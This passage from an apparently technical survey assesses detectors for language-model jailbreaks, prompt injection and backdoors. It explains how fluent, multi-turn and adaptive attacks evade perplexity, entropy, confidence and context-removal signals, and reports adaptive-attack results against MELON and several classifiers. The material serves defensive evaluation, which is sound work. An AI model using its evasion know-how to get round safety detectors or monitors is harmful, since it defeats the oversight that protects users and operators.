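Without prompt probabilities, a customer can't run CPD on OpenAI's models, but can still run SPD and ConfGuard on models that return answer probabilities. Wang and colleagues argue that ConfGuard suits commercial services because most interfaces return the top token probabilities, but that argument doesn't apply to a reasoning model that returns only text.

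A short list of alternatives also makes entropy less exact. Suppose the 20 listed tokens have a total probability of 0.98 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The hidden 0.02 could add about 0.08 to 0.31 nats of entropy, depending on how it is spread among the unlisted tokens. FJD has the same problem, because its temperature calculation needs every token. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, since the two differ only by a constant at each position.

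If a model's interface returns only text, a builder can still score prompts with an open model, use a separate classifier, or run CausalArmor, AttriGuard or AgentSentry on an agent's actions. Other providers set their own rules for returning probabilities, so a builder should send a test request to the exact model, with the intended reasoning setting, before choosing a detector.

### Combining detectors

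A combination helps only if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose each of two detectors has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%:

| Rule | TPR / FPR if errors are independent | TPR / FPR if errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either detector fires | 96% / 2% | 80% / 1% |
| Alarm only if both fire | 64% / 0.01% | 80% / 1% |

Flagging an input when either detector fires catches more attacks than using one detector, if the two miss different attacks. False alarms fall if both must fire and they wrongly flag different benign inputs. If the detectors make identical errors, neither rule improves on a single detector.

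Two perplexity filters with different scoring models are a poor combination against mixed attacks. Suppose half the attacks are gibberish and half are fluent, and each filter catches 95% of the gibberish and none of the fluent text. Together they can catch at most 50% of all attacks. Replacing one filter with an output detector that independently catches 60% of each kind would let the pair catch 98% of the gibberish and 60% of the fluent attacks, or 79% overall.

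Shi and colleagues tested a classifier that checks only whether an agent's tool call is plausible given the user's request, without access to the retrieved email. It could complement a perplexity filter. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to send an email, the classifier can flag the call even if the injection is fluent. If the user asked the agent to forward emails, the classifier may miss an injection that changes only the recipient. A perplexity filter might catch that injection if it contains gibberish, but both would probably miss it if it is fluent.

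The builder can measure the overlap by counting the attacks that both detectors miss. If each misses 200 of 1,000 attacks, both would miss about 40 of the same attacks if their errors were independent. If both actually miss 190, the second detector catches only ten attacks that the first misses. Counting the benign inputs that both wrongly flag shows whether requiring both alarms will reduce false positives. In the earlier example of a slower second classifier, 46% of the final alarms were real because the second classifier wrongly flagged only 2% of the benign inputs it received. If the same odd inputs confuse both detectors and the second wrongly flags 40% of the benign inputs it receives, only 4% of the final alarms will be real.

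A weak signal is also a poor way to decide which prompts to send to a slower classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used whole-prompt perplexity to choose which prompts to send to the first version of Llama Guard, which avoided eight of 17,297 calls. The benign prompts had high perplexity, which put this method at a disadvantage.

If either detector can flag an input, the combined false positive rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates, however much the false alarms overlap. A service with a 0.1% limit can therefore allow each detector 0.05%, then measure the combined rate on benign inputs that it didn't use to set the thresholds. If the false alarms overlap heavily, the service can lower both thresholds slightly and catch more attacks within the same limit. A trained classifier could weigh the two scores more flexibly, but it would need labelled attacks and might learn patterns that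 hold only for those attacks.

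## How fluent and adaptive inputs defeat each signal

Most published detection rates come from attacks not designed to evade the detector being tested. An attack can get past a perplexity filter because a person or a language model wrote it as ordinary prose, or because a program optimised it for fluency as well as for its effect. An adaptive attacker designs the attack to evade the detector itself. A detector that handles one of these cases may still fail in the others.

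### Perplexity filters and fluent text

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts used role play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings, and nobody had optimised them against the filter. They ran each prompt on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, at five filter thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter raised no perplexity alarm in any record, and 346 records (11.5%) were successful jailbreaks.

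The 3,000 records include each pairing of a prompt with a model five times, once for each threshold, so the 346 successes correspond to about 70 pairings. About 260 of the successes came from IBM's Granite 4.1 and 55 from Microsoft's Phi-4, while OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 had none.

The thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 are settings for what Pratap and colleagues call a token-ratio detector, which uses a window of ten tokens. The detector presumably compares each window with some baseline. Its thresholds aren't perplexities, so they aren't comparable with the thresholds of 400 and 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas used.

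The result would be stronger if the researchers had also run gibberish suffixes and ordinary requests through the same filter, because a filter with thresholds too high for any text would also flag nothing. Pratap and colleagues argue that no threshold could work, because the jailbreaks score at or below the benign average, but they don't publish the perplexity distributions. They also don't explain what happened to 803 records that the token-ratio rule filtered without an above-threshold signal.

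The attack success rate against Phi-4 was 24% without a defence and 11% with the filter, while the rate against Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5%. A filter that never raises an alarm shouldn't change any answers, so the differences may be random variation between runs or an effect of the unexplained filtering.

Even so, the main finding agrees with the earlier tests by Alon and Kamfonas and by Google, in which readable attacks escaped detection.

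Text optimised for fluency is slightly easier to detect than a role-play scenario written by a person. Windowed perplexity had some success against it on the benchmark by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, probably because the optimisation left a few improbable stretches, which a person would have no reason to write.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) optimised text against the perplexity filter in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. Almost all their adaptive inputs had lower perplexity than any prompt without an adversarial suffix, and the defence's success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 24% on three models. Jain and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a trade-off between fluency and attack success, most clearly against a windowed filter.

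### A limit on every rule that uses the same score

Whatever a detector measures, it can't separate attacks from benign inputs if both have the same scores. Let $P_a(s)$ be the share of attacks with score $s$, and $P_b(s)$ the share of benign inputs with that score. If the detector flags a set $A$ of scores, then

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_{s \in A} \left[P_a(s) - P_b(s)\right]$$

This sum is largest when $A$ contains exactly the scores that are more common among attacks. Because each distribution adds up to one, the largest value is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

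$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s} |P_a(s) - P_b(s)|$$

The table gives invented histograms for benign inputs and two sets of attacks:

| Inputs | Low score | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Gibberish attacks | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Fluent attacks | 45% | 30% | 18% | 7% |

For gibberish, the absolute differences from the benign row are 40, 10, 15 and 35 points. Half their sum, 50 points, is the limit on TPR minus FPR. Flagging the two highest groups reaches this limit, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%. For fluent attacks, the differences are 5, 0, 3 and 2 points, so the limit is 5 points. The same threshold catches 25% of fluent attacks and flags 20% of benign inputs. If the FPR must stay at or below 1%, no rule based on this score can catch more than 6% of fluent attacks.

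The limit applies to every rule that uses only this score, even a trained classifier that flags several separate ranges. Doing better requires another measurement. Suppose two scores are each high for half the benign inputs and half the attacks, so neither score alone can tell them apart. If the scores are always both high or both low on benign inputs, and only one is high on each attack, the pair separates them perfectly. An adaptive attacker therefore has to keep the combination of scores normal, as well as each score.

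Measured detection rates also give a minimum for the distance. On LLaMA-2-7B, CPD caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of benign prompts, so the distance between its score distributions in that test was at least about 0.62. Estimating the distance directly from histograms is less reliable because chance differences between small samples inflate the estimate. With many narrow bins and only 100 attacks, two samples from the same distribution can look far apart.

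The distance depends on the detector and the particular set of attacks. When attackers change their inputs, the previously measured TPR no longer applies. The FPR stays the same as long as the benign traffic does.

### The defender sees only the attacked version

Output probability detectors are based on the argument that an attack must change the output to succeed. This is true when comparing two versions of an input. In an earlier invented example, a jailbreak raised the probability of "Sure" as the first token from 0.02 to 0.96, and the total variation distance between the two first-token distributions was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

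But the defender receives only the version with the jailbreak. A request for a soup recipe may also give "Sure" a probability of 0.96 and the other tokens the same probabilities. The attack has moved the model's prediction from a refusal towards what the model normally predicts for harmless requests, so a detector that compares these probabilities with those for typical benign outputs may find nothing unusual.

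The same is true of a complete answer. Suppose an attack raises the log-probability of a 100-token harmful answer from −90 to −30. The change is large, but the final value is an average NLL of 0.3 per token, which could be normal for a benign answer of that length. To detect the attack, the defender would need the starting value, which they can't calculate without the clean request.

Detectors can alter or remove parts of the input to try to recover the missing comparison with a clean version. This works best when the attack is a separate part of the input, such as a suffix or an email. In a role-play jailbreak, the request and the attack are often the same sentences, so there may be no clean version to recover.

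A harmful answer has to contain harmful content. In their 2024 study, Kim and colleagues tested this using a deliberately simple rule that an answer was unsafe if it contained the word "purple". Attacks overcame every defence they tried that trained the model or checked the prompt. Checking the finished answer for the word can't fail, because the rule counts any answer without it as safe.

Real harms don't have an exact definition. A trained harmfulness classifier rejected 64.3% of answers from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Checking the content therefore requires defining harm instead of detecting an attack.

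### Entropy in the prompt

To stay below CPD's threshold, an attacker has to keep the next-token entropy of the added text close to the system prompt's level. This doesn't conflict directly with the attack's aim, because entropy in the prompt measures how predictable the prompt's text is, while the attacker cares about the model's answer. The requirement may still make an optimised suffix harder to find, because high-entropy positions offer more plausible tokens. This is an inference from how the signal works, not a measured result.

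Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to design suffixes that minimise the change in entropy. Their benchmark doesn't measure how well that would work. Some of its GCG suffixes were adapted to evade Llama Guard, but none were adapted to evade CPD. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend using CPD as a first check alongside a classifier that judges content, with regular recalibration.

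Human-written jailbreaks may evade CPD even if their writers don't know it exists. CPD looks for a point in the message where entropy rises and stays high, and a role-play story that reads as ordinary prose throughout may have no such point. The claims for CPD cover only suffixes at the end of a user's prompt, with attacks at the beginning of a prompt and injections in retrieved text left for future work.

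Adding up evidence can't help if the individual scores stay normal. Pratap and colleagues applied a cumulative sum to whole conversations, using ratings of how harmful each turn was instead of entropy. The attacks spread a harmful request over four turns that each looked harmless. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of these (12.1%). It raised an alarm in 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms didn't help identify which conversations ended in harm. The 15.1% isn't a false positive rate on ordinary users, because many of those other conversations were probably failed attacks.

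### Confidence in the first answer tokens

To evade SPD and Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), an attacker has to make the model begin its answer as confidently as it does for a benign request. A stronger jailbreak helps do this because it leaves less conflict between refusing and complying. An attacker who is only trying to jailbreak the model may therefore remove the signal unintentionally, as happened with GCG on Vicuna.

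A detector can also flag unusually high confidence, but the attacker then only has to keep the model's confidence within the normal range. This is probably easier than removing every trace of uncertainty, since confidence varies widely across benign prompts.

SPD is probably harder to match than a single confidence value because it uses 250 probabilities from five positions. The distance between the joint distributions in the earlier bound can be large even when each number looks normal. But compliant answers to harmful and harmless requests might have very similar openings, and then all 250 numbers would be similar. The SPD experiments don't show how much less often an attack would succeed if it also had to imitate benign probabilities at all five positions.

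### Runs of near-certain tokens

To evade ConfGuard, an attacker has to prevent the planted answer from containing a long run of near-certain tokens. This conflicts with the attack if it needs an exact string, such as a command or a web address. If many wordings would work, as in praise for a brand, normal uncertainty barely weakens the attack.

Unlike a jailbreak user, a backdoor attacker has to plant the attack before the model goes into service, and the defender can choose the detection threshold afterwards. If planted answers contain runs of eight near-certain tokens, the defender can lower the required run from ten to seven, although this will cause more false alarms. An attacker who can test the finished service can still choose when to use the trigger, but can't easily retrain the model.

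BAIT reports the closest adaptive test, in which an attacker could hide a planted answer from the scanner only by damaging the model's answers to clean prompts. This suggests that removing the signal from a fixed target can hurt the model's normal performance, but it doesn't show the same for ConfGuard, whose counter resets after a single break in a run.

### Predictions after a disturbance

An attacker who changes a photograph to fool a classifier can evade a noise test by making the wrong label as stable under noise as a normal photograph's label. Research on images gives little reason to count on this requiring a larger, more visible change to the photograph.

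*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested published defences, including the noise test by Roth and colleagues, with attacks designed for each one. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that these attacks circumvented thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. It concludes that people should design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence, because automatic adaptation is less effective. The high detection rates in the original papers therefore showed only that existing attacks produced the signals, not that attacks couldn't avoid them.

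For language models, the audit by Pratap and colleagues offers indirect evidence. Four of its defences alter the prompt. SmoothLLM changes random characters, Semantic Smoothing rewords the text, and Self-Denoised Smoothing masks words and asks the model to fill the gaps. All three combine the results for several copies by majority vote. Erase-and-Check removes text from the end and has a filter inspect what remains. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that succeeded, with the average over all six models and the figures for the two most vulnerable ones:

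| Defence | Six models | Granite 4.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 56% | 24% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 49% | 38% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0% | 62.5% | 32% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.7% | 28% | 36% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 43% | 20% |

None of the four gave consistent protection. The rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM had a p-value of about 0.03, but the researchers compared 30 model-defence combinations, so one result of this size could be chance. The fall on Granite under Self-Denoised Smoothing (p below 0.001) is much harder to attribute to chance.

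Erase-and-Check had the same average success rate whether it erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues take this to mean that the attack isn't confined to one part of the prompt. Changing a few characters of a story or rewording it faithfully doesn't alter its meaning.

These defences measure the model's answers or a filter's decisions, not shifts in probability, so a vote could hide a small shift in the prediction. Still, if jailbreaks mostly still work after the input is altered, a detector that looks for the attack to stop working will probably miss them.

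Backdoor attackers have the opposite problem. STRIP and RAP flag predictions that barely change when the input is perturbed, so the attacker needs a trigger that perturbation easily disrupts. Such a trigger also fails more often in normal use, though this may matter little if the attacker controls the whole input and can, for example, put the trigger in the one position where it works.

### Actions after part of the context is removed

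When an agent sends a private file to a stranger, something in its context is usually the cause. If the user didn't ask for the action, its dependence on an untrusted passage is difficult to avoid. Removal tests for that dependence, so it is the signal that conflicts most with the attacker's aim, at least in principle. But the attacker can look for actions that also seem to depend on the user's request.

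*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested a related defence called MELON. It runs the agent normally and then again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the second run produces one of the same tool calls, MELON flags the tool results as containing an injection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, 76% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of MELON, and 95% succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The successful injections caused the harmful tool call in the normal run but not in the second one.

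MELON compares tool calls and doesn't use probabilities, so its failure doesn't transfer automatically to CausalArmor. But an action that depends on both the request and the email can be a problem for CausalArmor too. Here is an invented case:

| Context | Probability of the action | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | – |
| Without the user's request | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| Without the email | 0.03 | 3.40 |

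With its default margin, CausalArmor would let this action through, because removing the request causes the larger shift. A larger margin would catch it, but would also flag more legitimate actions that need both a request and a document, such as paying an invoice. This is an inference from CausalArmor's rule, and the MELON experiment didn't measure these shifts.

The wrong-recipient attacks that got past AgentSentry point to the same weakness as the MELON test. Removing a passage can show that it influenced an action, but not whether the user wanted that influence.

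### Adaptive tests of language-model defences

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did not include a perplexity filter or a detector that reads the model's output probabilities. They did include several other detectors, so the study shows what can happen to a detector with good published results when an attacker works against it. The researchers used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the results for detectors:

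| Detector | What it checks | Successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Text, with a classifier | Over 90% |
| PiGuard | Text, with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Whether a tool call appears without the user's request | 95% |

The automated attacks on the four classifiers received the detector's confidence score and decision after each attempt. A real service can hide both, which would make an automated search harder. But that wouldn't be enough, because the human participants succeeded in every scenario with only limited information and feedback. In a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

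In the most relevant adaptive study of perplexity filters, Shi and colleagues at Google tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, including a perplexity filter, against three methods of producing injections. Injections optimised while the defence was active did at least as well as those optimised on the undefended model in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method. They did worse in the other eight, but this doesn't mean that the defence was robust. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback while remaining just as vulnerable to an attack found by other means. An evaluation should therefore include attacks made for the undefended model as well as adaptive ones.

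The classifier that judges an agent's tool call without seeing the retrieved text held up best of the defences. An injection can influence it only through the tool call. This supports asking what caused an action instead of whether a text looks unusual.

Google responded to these results by training Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues report that this made the model more resistant, but say it can't cover every attack and recommend several layers of defence. Their caution seems justified. Nasr and colleagues tested another model trained to resist injections, and found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark but 96% of the time under an adaptive attack. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

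An attacker who can try repeatedly may get past even a good detector. If a detector has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. A service can reduce this risk by blocking accounts after several alarms, but this is harder when the attacker sends emails from many addresses or publishes many web pages.

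To test a probability-based detector, its builder should let a tester see the code and scores, then count the inputs that both evade the detector and achieve the attacker's aim. Counting evasion alone would exaggerate the detector's weakness, because an input can look normal but no longer work as an attack. The threshold should stay at the false positive rate the service can tolerate, and the results should include the number of attempts. If the tester fails, that is evidence only that the detector withstands the methods and effort used in the test, since Nasr and colleagues point out that such experiments can never prove a defence robust.
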